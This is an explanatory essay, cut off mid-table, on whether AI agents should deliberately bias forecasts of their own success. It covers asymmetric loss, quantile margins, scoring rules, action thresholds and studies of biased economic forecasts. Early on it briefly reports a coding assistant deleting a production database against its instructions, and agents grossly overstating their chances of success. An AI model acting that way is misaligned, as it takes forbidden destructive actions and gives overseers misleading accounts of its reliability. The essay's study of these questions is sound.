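# When AI agents should deliberately bias forecasts of their own success

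## What a forecast of success is, and when it is biased

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Before it starts, people often want to know whether the task will succeed, how long it will take and what could go wrong, and the agent itself can forecast this. Under decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, the agent should give a single number that leans towards caution when an error in one direction does more harm than an equal error in the other. Under norms of honest reporting, its numbers should match what happens, so that 80 percent of the tasks given an 80 percent chance succeed. The dispute is over whether an agent should ever deliberately introduce bias and, if so, at what point between its evidence and its actions.

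Suppose an agent has to migrate a company's live database to a new server during a maintenance window. Its evidence might include logs of earlier migrations and a rehearsal on a copy of the database. On that evidence, the migration has an 80 percent chance of success, and its duration has a mean of 60 minutes and a standard deviation of 15. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the durations are normally distributed. The loss from a failed migration is nine times the gain from a successful one, and a minute of overrun is nine times as bad as a reserved minute that goes unused.

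Both the danger and the doubt about the forecast are realistic. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against its instructions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of success. Some agents that succeeded 22 percent of the time predicted 77 percent.

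### Four things that people call a forecast

The word "forecast" covers at least four things in the database case. The *best estimate* is the probability or distribution that the agent's evidence supports before anyone adjusts it for possible consequences: here, an 80 percent chance of success and a spread of durations centred on 60 minutes. The *report* is the number the agent gives someone else, which might be 80 percent or a more cautious 60 percent. The *decision* is whether to start tonight, postpone, or call in an engineer. A *promise* commits the agent or the company to a result, as when the company tells its customers that the service will be back by 2 a.m. Any of these can change while the others stay the same. For example, an agent can estimate an 80 percent chance of success, report 80 percent, and still decide not to start.

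Software firms have long confused forecasts with plans and prices. In *Software Effort Estimation Terminology*, Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold followed 32 projects in one Norwegian company and asked the person responsible for each estimate to write down the "most likely effort". Only six did so. Seventeen gave figures closer to a plan or a price, typically with a buffer against risk, and the researchers could not classify the other nine. The six projects overran their estimates by 11 percent on average, while the seventeen came in 8 percent under. Without the buffers, the seventeen would have overrun by about 10 percent. The samples are small, but the two groups were about equally optimistic, and one looked rash and the other careful because they used the same term for different quantities. A manager who mistakes a buffered figure for the most likely one and adds another buffer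 allows for the same risk twice.

An AI agent can be designed so that its reported forecast does not affect its decisions. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) obtains an agent's stated probability through a separate query, and the agent doesn't use the answer to decide when to stop or how to use tools. In such a set-up, lowering the stated number would not make the agent more careful. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, make a similar distinction for human judgement. Their diagram runs from evidence to an internal estimate to a report, with unequal losses influencing the report. So a person who gives a high figure for a disaster may have the same internal estimate as a person who gives a lower one.

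### Durations: loss functions, point forecasts and quantiles

A *loss function* assigns a penalty to each possible error. For the maintenance window, suppose each unused reserved minute carries a penalty of 1 unit. If the company reserves 70 minutes and the migration takes 60, the penalty is 10 units. If it reserves 50 minutes and the migration takes 60, the penalty is 90 units. This is an *asymmetric loss* because the penalties differ even though both errors are 10 minutes.

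A *point forecast* is a single number for an uncertain quantity, such as "60 minutes". The number alone does not specify which feature of the distribution it represents. Suppose that, instead of following a bell curve, nine migrations in ten take 55 minutes and the tenth takes 105. The mean is still 60 and the standard deviation still 15, but the median, the value that splits the outcomes in half, is 55. Whether the mean or the median is the right forecast depends on the loss function. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) sets out the standard results: the best point forecast is the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error.

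Gneiting also shows that the best-informed forecaster can lose when nobody settles this in advance. He simulated a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters over 100,000 days. A statistician who knew how the prices arose forecast the true mean each day, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against her 0.97), and the optimist had the lowest error relative to the forecast. When the statistician knew the scoring function and tailored her forecasts to it, she matched or beat the others on every measure. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a point forecast must either disclose the scoring function or name the feature they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile.

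A *quantile* is the value that an uncertain quantity stays below with a given probability. For the migration, the 90 percent quantile is about 79 minutes (60 plus 1.28 standard deviations), and one migration in ten will take longer. The 19 minutes between the mean and this quantile are a *margin*, the amount by which a point forecast moves towards caution. When a minute of overrun is nine times as bad as an idle minute, this margin minimizes the expected loss.

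### Probabilities: calibration, discrimination and scoring

The question "Will it succeed?" calls for a *probability forecast*, a stated chance that an event will happen. A single outcome provides little evidence of a forecast's quality. If the migration fails, the 80 percent forecast is not refuted, because an event with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five. Evaluators therefore look at many forecasts together and check for two properties.

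*Calibration* is how closely stated chances match actual success rates. If an agent gives 100 migrations an 80 percent chance each and 60 succeed, its calibration error is 20 percentage points. When forecasts vary, evaluators usually sort them into bins (*Agentic Self-Awareness* uses ten) and average the gaps between forecast and success rate, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher chances to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. AUROC equals the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. If two successful tasks had forecasts of 90 and 70 percent and two failed tasks had 80 and 30, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A score of 0.5 is no better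 than chance, and a score of 1 means every success had a higher forecast than every failure.

To put a single figure on a forecast, one needs a scoring rule. The oldest in common use is the *Brier score*, (q − Y)², where q is the stated probability and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better. An agent that states 80 percent scores 0.04 if the migration succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. If its best estimate is also 80 percent, it should expect a score of

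0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

Now let it shade the report down to 60 percent, with the same best estimate. The score becomes 0.16 on success and 0.36 on failure, and the expected score rises to 0.20. Overstating does as much damage: a report of 100 percent also gives an expected 0.20. In general, if p is the best estimate, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term comes from the task's uncertainty, and no choice of report can reduce it. The second is the penalty for moving the report q away from the best estimate p, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The Brier score is therefore a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that stating the best estimate gives the best expected score. The proof assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the outcome, which is a lot to assume about an agent that will carry out the migration itself.

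The Brier score ignores the company's costs, but it is easy to build a scoring rule that includes them. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of elementary scoring rules, each tied to one ratio of costs. For the migration, the matching rule gives a penalty of 9 if the report was above 90 percent and the migration fails, and a penalty of 1 if the report was below 90 percent and the migration would have succeeded. If the agent's best estimate is 80 percent, the expected penalty is 0.8 for reporting 80 percent and 1.8 for reporting 95 percent, but it is also 0.8 for reporting 30 percent. The rule is therefore proper but not *strictly* proper, meaning that no report has a better expected score than the best estimate, but other reports can tie with it. So even a rule based on the migration's own costs does not reward the agent for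 lowering its report from 80 percent to 30. Averaging these elementary rules evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the Brier score, which is strictly proper.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so a low or high score does not show which is responsible. The table gives four ways of forecasting the same 100 migrations, 80 of which succeed.

| What the agent states | Calibrated? | AUROC | Mean Brier score |
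|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent for all 100 | yes | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 60 percent for all 100 | no | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 100 percent for 50 that all succeed; 60 percent for 50 of which 30 succeed | yes | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| The same sorting, with every figure 20 points lower | no | 0.81 | 0.16 |

The agent in the top row is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a safe migration from a risky one. The agent in the bottom row can tell them apart but lowers every forecast, and it gets the same Brier score. The lower half of the table also shows that lowering every forecast uniformly does not change AUROC. As Dimitriadis and colleagues note, any change that keeps the forecasts in the same order leaves the ROC curve unchanged. An evaluator who looks only at AUROC will therefore never notice this kind of deliberate bias.

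This happens with real agents too. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure? (2026)* found that training lowered an agent's average stated confidence from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, depending on the method, while only 5.7 percent of steps succeeded. Much of the gain in Brier score came from learning the base rate, the overall frequency of success, which does not help identify the steps that will fail. Rabanser and colleagues likewise found, across 15 models, that calibration was noticeably better in recent ones, but discrimination had improved on only one of their two benchmarks.

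### Three senses of "biased"

In statistics, a forecast method is biased if its errors don't average to zero. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, gives an example of ten temperature forecasts with a typical miss of 2.8 degrees. On average they were only 0.8 degrees too warm, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. A company that reserves 79 minutes for migrations that average 60 has a bias of plus 19 minutes in this sense, but reserving the extra time may be the right choice.

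Statistical bias can improve accuracy. Hahn and Harris note that mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, so an estimate with a little bias and much less variance can be more accurate overall. Suppose someone wants to estimate a success rate from five observed migrations. The observed proportion is an unbiased estimate. The Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior, a common alternative, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so five successes out of five give 86 percent instead of 100. If the true rate is 80 percent, the Bayesian estimate is about 9 points too low on average, but its mean squared error is 0.024, compared with 0.032 for the observed proportion.

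"Biased" can also describe a belief that the evidence does not support. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024) surveys the philosophical accounts, including Thomas Kelly's, on which bias is a systematic departure from a norm. One plausible norm is to believe in accordance with one's evidence. Suppose the evidence supports an 80 percent chance of success for every migration, but an agent forecasts 90 percent for those with confidently worded instructions and 70 percent for the rest. The agent violates this norm, so its estimates are biased even if the two kinds of migration are equally common and its average error is therefore zero.

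Suppose an agent's logs leave out every migration that crashed, so that they support a forecast of 95 percent when the true rate is 80. Kelly would count the resulting belief as biased because it departs from the truth. The reviewer of his book *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* disagrees, since a thinker who follows misleading evidence is mistaken without being biased. The reviewer's view is more useful for a forecasting agent, which can follow its evidence but has no separate access to the truth. Philosophers also dispute whether "bias" has a neutral sense, and *Comments on Kelly* (Berker 2025) argues against positing one. That dispute matters little for forecasting, as long as nobody infers from a statistical bias that someone has reasoned badly.

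Finally, people call a statement biased when it misleads. An agent that says "my best estimate is 60 percent" when its best estimate is 80 percent is misleading, however sound its reasoning. Its statement lacks what the meteorologist Allan Murphy, in *What is a good forecast?* (1993), called *consistency*, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. He distinguished this from *quality*, the match between a forecast and what happens, and *value*, the benefit to people who use the forecast to make decisions. A forecast can have quality without consistency. If an agent's evidence supports 60 percent, it says 80, and by luck 80 percent of its migrations succeed, its reports have excellent calibration but still misstate its estimate. Conversely, "reserve 79 minutes; nine migrations in ten finish within that" misleads nobody, even though 79 minutes has a large statistical bias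 as a forecast of the duration.

*Deliberate bias*, then, means intentionally moving an internal estimate or a report away from the best estimate because of the consequences of errors. The JWGFVR guide allows that deliberately overforecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, may be justified when a miss would do serious harm, but warns that scores based on squared error will penalize such forecasts heavily. In the database case, the agent's best estimate of success is 80 percent, but at these stakes starting is worthwhile only above an action threshold of 90 percent, so something has to change. The agent could lower its estimate, report a lower chance than it estimates, require better odds before it starts, or promise less. Which of these, if any, should it do when failure would be serious?

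## Why unequal costs make the best single-number forecast biased

The best single-number forecast for the database migration was 79 minutes, rather than the unbiased 60. Economists worked out the general result between 1969 and 1997. They also looked for it in published forecasts of growth, inflation and budget deficits. Those forecasts are often biased, but the economists found it hard to tell whether the forecasters were being cautious or forecasting badly.

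### From a constant margin to a varying one

Classical prediction theory measures an error by its square, so a forecast that is ten minutes too long counts as just as bad as one that is ten minutes too short. In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, Granger (1969, reprinted 2001) objected that costs in economics and management are unlikely to be quadratic and will often be asymmetric. He proved that, under fairly general conditions, forecasters don't need to bias their forecasts if their costs are symmetric. If their costs are not symmetric, he proposed adding a constant to the usual forecast, which he described as useful "although suboptimal".

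Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) point out in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* that Granger's constant is exactly right only if the outcomes follow a normal distribution with constant variance and the loss depends only on the forecast error. They then kept the normal distribution but let its variance change over time. The best forecast in that case is the mean plus a margin that depends only on the loss function and the variance at the time of the forecast. Without normality, the margin also depends on other features of the distribution, such as how lopsided it is.

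Two tasks with the same expected duration can therefore call for different forecasts. Christoffersen and Diebold illustrated this in the first version of their paper (1994) with a GARCH process, a standard model of financial returns in which calm and turbulent periods alternate. In this model, past returns help predict how large the next swing will be, but not whether the next return will be above or below average. The best forecast therefore changes over time under asymmetric loss but stays constant under squared error.

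### Is one more minute worth reserving?

The migration's penalties, 9 units per minute of overrun and 1 per idle minute, are an example of what economists call *linear-linear loss*, or linlin. In general, the penalty is *a* for each minute of under-prediction (an overrun) and *b* for each minute of over-prediction (idle time).

Let f be the number of minutes reserved and F(f) the probability that the migration finishes within them. Reserving one more minute saves a if the migration would otherwise overrun, and adds b if it would have finished in time, because the extra minute then goes unused. On average, the extra minute saves a × (1 − F(f)) and adds b × F(f).

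At 60 minutes, half of all migrations overrun, so an extra minute saves 4.5 units and adds only 0.5. At 70 minutes, a quarter still overrun, and an extra minute saves 2.3 and adds 0.7. At 90 minutes, only about 2 percent overrun, and the extra minute saves 0.2 but adds 1.0, so the company has reserved too much. The best reservation lies where the two amounts are equal, which gives

F(f) = a / (a + b).

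The best forecast is the a/(a + b) quantile. For the migration, a/(a + b) is 9/10, so the best forecast is the 90 percent quantile, or about 79 minutes. If a and b were equal, it would be the median. Christoffersen and Diebold note that the rule doesn't require a normal distribution, since one can read the value off a plot of the cumulative distribution, whatever its shape.

Reserving 79 minutes instead of 60 cuts the company's expected loss by more than half, even though the forecast is then 19 minutes too high on average. With 60 minutes reserved, overrun and idle time each average 6 minutes (counting migrations with no overrun or no idle time as zero), so the expected loss is 6 × 9 + 6 × 1 = 60. With 79 minutes reserved, overrun averages 0.7 minutes and idle time averages 20, so the expected loss is about 26.

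The derivation requires F(f) to be the agent's unbiased estimate, from the evidence, of its chance of finishing in time. Otherwise the calculation gives the wrong answer. Suppose a cautious agent first shifts its whole distribution of durations up by 19 minutes and then takes the 90 percent quantile. It reserves 98 minutes, and its expected loss rises from 26 to 39. So the theorem supports biasing the point forecast, but not the best estimate the agent computes it from.

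### When large overruns are disproportionately bad

Under linear-linear loss, the sixtieth minute of overrun is as bad as the first. Often it's worse, because a migration that ends ten minutes late may inconvenience a few night-time users while one that ends an hour late may delay the start of business. *Linex loss* (short for linear-exponential) describes such cases. Writing x for the actual duration minus the forecast, it is proportional to

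exp(cx) − cx − 1,

where c is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss rises (Christoffersen and Diebold call it a, like the penalty in linear-linear loss). When x is large and positive the exponential dominates, and when x is large and negative the loss is roughly linear. If c is 0.1 per minute, an overrun of 10 minutes has a loss of 0.72 and an equally large early finish has a loss of 0.37, only about half as much. For errors of an hour, the losses are 396 and 5.

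Under a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(c(Y − f)) is exp(c(μ − f) + c²σ²/2), where Y is the duration. Putting this into the expected loss and setting the derivative with respect to f to zero leaves a simple condition: the exponent must be zero. Hence

f = μ + (c/2)σ².

The best forecast is the mean plus a margin equal to half of c times the variance. For the migration, where c is 0.1 and the variance is 225, the margin is about 11 minutes.

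Margins grow with uncertainty under both loss functions, but at different rates. If the standard deviation doubles from 15 to 30 minutes, the margin under linear-linear loss also doubles, from 19 minutes to 38, because the 90 percent quantile is always 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. Under linex loss, the margin quadruples, from 11 minutes to 45. Both margins grow because a wider spread makes overruns longer and early finishes earlier by similar amounts, but overruns carry the heavier penalty, so it's worth accepting more idle time to avoid them. The margin grows faster under linex loss because very long overruns now dominate the average penalty.

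### Why a fixed margin can be worse than none

Adding 19 minutes to every estimate works for the migration but does badly on a task with a very predictable duration. The table gives the expected linear-linear loss at three levels of uncertainty, again with overruns nine times as bad as idle time. These figures don't depend on the mean duration.

| Standard deviation (minutes) | Loss when forecasting the mean | Loss with a fixed 19-minute margin | Loss with the 90 percent quantile | Margin the quantile implies (minutes) |
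|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 19 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 60 | 26 | 26 | 19 |
| 30 | 120 | 67 | 53 | 38 |

For the task with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the 19-minute margin costs more than twice as much as no margin. The task practically never overruns its reservation, so the company pays for 19 idle minutes every time to avoid overruns that average less than a minute. With these costs, the fixed margin is worse than the unadjusted mean whenever the standard deviation is below about 4.8 minutes. Christoffersen and Diebold found the same pattern for linex loss, where a constant margin suits average conditions but does worse than the unadjusted mean in very calm periods.

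A percentage margin has a similar defect. Adding 32 percent raises a 60-minute forecast to 79 minutes, but it also adds 96 minutes to a five-hour file copy that always finishes within a few minutes of its forecast. A single percentage would suit every task only if uncertainty grew in proportion to duration. To set margins well, an agent needs to know how uncertain each task is, which is harder than knowing to be careful in general.

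### What the result assumes

The calculation treats the costs as known. In practice a company may have only a rough idea of how bad an overrun is, but a margin based on a rough estimate can still be better than none. Suppose the agent reserves 79 minutes on the assumption that overruns are nine times as bad, when they are only three times as bad. Its expected loss is 22, compared with 19 if it had reserved 70 minutes and 24 if it had forecast the mean, with no margin. The 79-minute reservation does better than the mean as long as a minute of overrun is more than about 2.6 times as bad as an idle one.

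It also assumes the distribution of errors is known, and mistakes about that distribution can be more serious. An agent that believes its standard deviation is 7.5 minutes when it is really 15 will reserve 70 minutes and overrun about one time in four, though it expects to overrun one time in ten. Its expected loss is 33 instead of 26.

The best forecast also depends on the shape of the distribution, especially in the tails. Suppose durations follow a lognormal distribution, which has a longer right tail than the bell curve, with the same mean and standard deviation as before. At a cost ratio of 9 to 1, the best forecast moves only from 79 minutes to 80. At 99 to 1 it moves from 95 to 103, and at 999 to 1 from 106 to 125. The higher the cost ratio, the further into the tail the best forecast lies, where the agent has the least data. Linex loss can't be used with a lognormal distribution,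 because the average of its exponential term is infinite. Every forecast then has an infinite expected loss, so the formula based on the variance doesn't apply.

An oddly shaped distribution can even reverse the direction of the bias. In the earlier case, nine migrations in ten last 55 minutes and the tenth lasts 105, so the mean is still 60. If a minute of overrun is eight times as bad as a minute of idle time, the best reservation is 55 minutes, which is below the mean. Covering the rare long migration would take 50 extra minutes, which would be wasted nine times in ten. If a minute of overrun is ten times as bad, the best reservation jumps to 105 minutes. An agent that just added a margin to the mean would not find either answer.

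The third assumption is that someone will use the forecast for only one decision. But the engineers who check the data after the migration might also see the figure of 79 minutes and plan to arrive then. For them, each minute that a finished database sits waiting is nine times as bad as each minute they arrive early, so their best forecast is the 10 percent quantile, about 41 minutes. Their expected loss is 180 if they use 79 minutes, 60 if they use the mean, and 26 if they use their own quantile. They can't remove the margin from the forecast unless they know how large it is. A planner who adds up the margins of many subtasks has a related problem.

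Naming the quantile doesn't always settle what a good forecast is, because many loss functions have the same quantile as their best forecast. With perfect models, these loss functions would produce the same ranking of forecasters. But Patton shows that when forecasters use misspecified models or have to estimate their parameters, the ranking can depend on which loss function an evaluator picks. He recommends that people who request forecasts specify the exact loss function they will use.

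### Are economic forecasters cautious or irrational?

Published economic forecasts offer a way to check whether anyone behaves like this. Many are biased, and economists long assumed symmetric loss and so treated the bias as evidence that forecasters use information badly. In *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002) instead assumed that forecasters were rational and asked what loss function would explain their forecasts.

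Their key parameter, α, equals a/(a + b) under linear-linear loss, and is 0.5 for a symmetric forecaster. The simplest version of the method estimates α as the share of outcomes that fall below the forecast. If 18 of 20 migrations finish within the reserved time, the estimate is 0.9, which implies a cost ratio of 9 to 1.

That share alone proves little, because some value of α fits any share. Testing whether the forecaster is rational also requires information it had at the time. Suppose an agent's migrations overrun 10 percent of the time overall, but 40 percent of the time when the previous one also overran. No single value of α fits both figures. The agent has failed to learn from its last error, and asymmetric loss of this form does not explain that failure.

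Elliott and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of government budget deficits by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for the G7 countries and by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for four of them. Both organisations tended to predict larger deficits than occurred. For the IMF's current-year forecasts for Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, α was at or below 0.25 once the researchers included past errors or deficits. Because the data record surpluses, this means that the loss from a deficit worse than forecast was at least three times the loss from one better than forecast by the same amount. The researchers rejected rationality in 36 cases when they assumed symmetric linear loss, but in seven when they allowed asymmetry.

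A bias towards pessimism about deficits makes sense for an organisation that wants governments to control their spending. But each series had only about 20 observations, and the results changed when Grolmusz (2023), in *Essays on Economic Forecasting Under General Loss Functions*, repeated the exercise with data from 1980 to 2017. With the same linear-linear loss, she rejected symmetry in about 10 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent in the original study. Her estimates for the IMF's current-year forecasts for Italy were between 0.43 and 0.45, close to symmetric. Her sample only partly overlaps with theirs, so the forecasters may have changed, but an estimated cost ratio that depends this much on the years sampled is not a good guide to anyone's stable preferences.

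A larger study, *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005), used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected quarterly predictions for the US economy since 1968. It covered the 108 participants who had made at least 20 forecasts of nominal output growth, 90 of whom predicted too little growth on average. This time the researchers used squared errors, with separate weights for predictions that were too high and too low. When they assumed the weights were equal, they rejected rationality at the 5 percent level for between 19 and 56 forecasters, depending on which past information they included. When they let the weights differ, they rejected it for between 3 and 14, and chance alone would produce about five.

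A modest asymmetry in the forecasters' preferences was enough to make their forecasts look rational. Most estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5, and a value of 0.4 means weighting over-predictions of growth one and a half times as heavily as under-predictions. Elliott and colleagues contrast this with the equity premium puzzle in finance, where explaining historical share returns requires investors to be implausibly averse to risk.

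They also used a separate survey, which records where its participants work, to check whether forecasters with more reason to be cautious were more biased. They could not reject the hypothesis of rational forecasting with symmetric costs for any of six academics, but at the 10 percent level they rejected it for one of 12 forecasters in industry and six of 15 in banking. This is the right kind of evidence because it links the bias to something other than the forecasts themselves, but the sample had only 33 people, some with as few as ten forecasts.

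Rejections would fall even if forecasters were irrational, because letting α vary makes the test easier to pass, and with so few forecasts per person, the test often misses real mistakes. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge this. They also show that the standard test can pass a forecaster whose reasoning errors cancel out the effect of asymmetric loss, and can have a 90 percent chance of rejecting a perfectly rational forecaster with strongly asymmetric loss. So their results undermine the earlier case that forecasters are irrational without establishing that they are rational.

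### Why an observer cannot easily tell caution from incompetence

Two agents could both forecast 79 minutes for every migration, but for different reasons. One knows that migrations average 60 minutes and adds a margin because overruns are nine times as bad as finishing early. The other cares equally about errors in both directions but wrongly believes that migrations average 79 minutes. Their errors would be identical, so observing more similar migrations wouldn't show which agent is which. Economists call it an *identification problem* when different explanations fit the data equally well, no matter how much data of the same kind is collected.

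The problem remains even if the observer knows that the agent is rational. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, argue that forecasts and outcomes alone do not identify a loss function, because many loss functions have the same best forecast. At most, an observer can estimate which feature of the distribution the forecaster reports, such as the 90 percent quantile.

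Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, describe such a family for quantiles. Each member applies an increasing function to both the forecast and the outcome, then calculates linear-linear loss from the results. For example, the loss could be the difference between the *squares* of the forecast and actual durations. With a forecast of 60 minutes, a migration that takes 70 minutes has a loss of 1,300 (4,900 − 3,600), while one that takes 50 has a loss of 1,100. With logarithms instead of squares, the losses are 0.15 and 0.18 respectively. The overrun is worse under the first loss function and the early finish is worse under the second, but the best forecast under both is the median. The transformation changes how much the loss shifts when the forecast moves by a minute, but it does so by the same factor whether the migration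 runs over or finishes early, so the best forecast stays the same.

An observer who finds that half of an agent's migrations overrun therefore can't conclude that the agent treats the two kinds of error alike. Grolmusz illustrates this with the IMF and OECD deficit forecasts, which fit loss functions that are asymmetric in either direction. Estimates like those of Elliott and colleagues can reveal the direction of asymmetry only if the loss depends on the forecast error and not also on the level of the forecast or outcome. Grolmusz argues that anyone who uses the method should defend this assumption for their own case. It isn't obviously true for tasks, because a ten-minute overrun probably matters more in a 20-minute window than in a five-hour one. Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012) show in *On the Recoverability of Forecasters' Preferences* that most loss functions, though not the quantile family,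 can in theory be recovered, but only if the forecaster faces sufficiently varied situations.

The difficulty gets worse if the loss function may change with circumstances. *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts* (Capistrán, 2008) found that the US central bank under-predicted inflation from late 1968 until Paul Volcker became its chairman in 1979, and over-predicted it from then until 1998. Capistrán explains this by a change in the bank's preferences. In his account, the bank considered inflation below target worse than inflation above it before Volcker, and the opposite under Volcker and his successors. That may be right, as Volcker was famously tough on inflation. But forecasters who were slow to notice inflation rising in the 1970s and falling in the 1980s would have left much the same record. The explanation is hard to refute if we can assume that preferences changed whenever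 the bias did.

Seong and Lee (2025) studied a more recent case in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* They found that the bank's forecasts from 1999 to 2024 were too high when inflation was below target and too low when it was above target. A fixed fear of either high or low inflation would push the forecasts in only one direction. A more likely explanation is that the bank leans towards its own target, perhaps because it has too much faith in its ability to reach it. They also found that correcting the bias usually made the forecasts more accurate, but this doesn't rule out deliberate bias, since removing a deliberate margin would normally reduce squared error too. The change of direction is better evidence against deliberate bias, though it would also fit a loss function that depends on the state of the economy.

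So a flexible enough loss function can justify almost any bias. An observer can rule out a loss function only by making assumptions, and Patton and Timmermann describe a trade-off in which stronger assumptions about how the data arise allow weaker ones about the loss function. The observer can also check how extreme the loss function would have to be to justify a forecast. Suppose the two agents are given a routine task that averages 60 minutes with a standard deviation of only 2. The cautious agent now forecasts 63 minutes. If the other still forecasts 79, it could claim to be even more cautious, but with normally distributed durations and linear-linear loss, 79 minutes would be the best forecast only if overruns were more than a billion billion times as bad as idle time.

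This check works because the tasks differ in uncertainty and the spread of each is known. A short record of similar tasks is much less informative. For example, an agent that reports its 90 percent quantile should overrun about twice in 20 migrations. But an agent that reports its 80 percent quantile, which suits a cost ratio of 4 to 1, still has about a 21 percent chance of overrunning at most twice.

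Unlike economists studying central banks, a company that uses an agent can set the cost ratio before the agent makes any forecasts, so the agent can't later choose a ratio to match its errors. If the company sets a ratio of 9 to 1 and the agent never overruns on routine migrations but overruns half the time on difficult ones, the agent's margins are wrong, even if its overall overrun rate is the 10 percent that ratio implies.

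## Lowering the forecast probability versus raising the threshold for acting

The company can reserve 79 minutes for a migration that the agent still expects to take 60. Similarly, the agent can keep its 80 percent estimate of success but require better odds before it starts. Alternatively, a designer could lower the probability until an ordinary rule, such as "start if success is more likely than failure", gives the cautious answer. With the right adjustment, the two methods always lead one decision-maker to the same choice. The difference matters once anyone else uses the number, because only the first method preserves the agent's actual estimate.

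### The action threshold

Let p be the best estimate of the chance of success, G the gain from a success and L the loss from a failure, and suppose that declining is worth zero. Starting then has an expected value of

pG − (1 − p)L,

which is positive when

p > L / (L + G).

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*. For the migration, L is 9 and G is 1, so the threshold is 0.9. At an 80 percent chance of success, starting has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the agent should decline even though it expects the migration to succeed. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example from banking, in which it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

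Declining is worth zero only if waiting does no harm. Suppose the old server is failing and postponing the migration would lose 5 units. Starting now only has to beat −5, so the threshold falls to (9 − 5)/10 = 0.4, and an agent that forecasts an 80 percent chance of success should go ahead. Elkan advises measuring every gain and loss from one baseline, the situation before the decision, because it is easy to count something twice. For example, someone might count the 1 unit from a successful migration both as a gain from starting and as a missed opportunity from declining, which would lower the original threshold from 0.90 to 0.82.

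Some tests of language models use the same formula. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) analyses tests that give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least t. When t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the model's choice is the same as the agent's choice about its migration. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version and notes that this kind of rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

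### Dividing the odds by nine

The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 90 percent corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Requiring odds above 9 is the same as dividing the odds by 9 and requiring a result above 1, which corresponds to a probability above 50 percent. For the migration, the odds are 4 to 1. Dividing by 9 gives 0.44 to 1, or a probability of about 31 percent, so the agent declines. The adjustment moves every best estimate above 90 percent to a value above 50 percent, and every one below 90 percent to a value below 50 percent, so the agent makes the same decisions as it would by requiring 90 percent without the adjustment.

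A designer might prefer to lower the forecast because many systems already have a threshold of 0.5 built in. Engineers can get the same effect by changing the system's training data instead of its output. Elkan proved that multiplying the number of failures in the training data by nine makes a threshold of 0.5 produce the same decisions as a threshold of 0.9. If an agent's records contain 80 successful migrations and 20 failures, the altered records contain 80 successes and 180 failures, for a success rate of 80/260, which is again 31 percent.

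Elkan nevertheless recommends training on the original data, then making the decision from the predicted probabilities and the consequences of each possible decision, because altering the balance of examples had little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produced. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, a later paper, reports a more serious problem in medicine. Models trained on rebalanced data were no better at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, and they greatly overestimated the risk of the rarer outcome. A doctor who relied on such a model might send a patient with an ovarian tumour for specialized surgery too readily. With accurate probabilities, doctors can choose thresholds to suit their own patients and health system.

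### When someone else uses the lowered number

Suppose the agent divides its odds of success by nine and reports the resulting probability to three users. The first is migrating the live database with software that always starts the migration if the forecast is above 50 percent. The second is rehearsing on a copy, where a failure is as bad as a success is good, so the right threshold is 50 percent. The third is migrating the live database and already applies the 90 percent threshold. The table shows each user's choice and its expected value, for a migration with an 80 percent chance of success and one with a 95 percent chance.

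| User | Threshold | 80 percent, reported as 80 | 80 percent, reported as 31 | 95 percent, reported as 95 | 95 percent, reported as 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live database, fixed rule | 0.5 | starts, −1.0 | declines, 0 | starts, +0.5 | starts, +0.5 |
| Rehearsal on a copy | 0.5 | starts, +0.6 | declines, 0 | starts, +0.9 | starts, +0.9 |
| Live database, correct rule | 0.9 | declines, 0 | declines, 0 | starts, +0.5 | declines, 0 |

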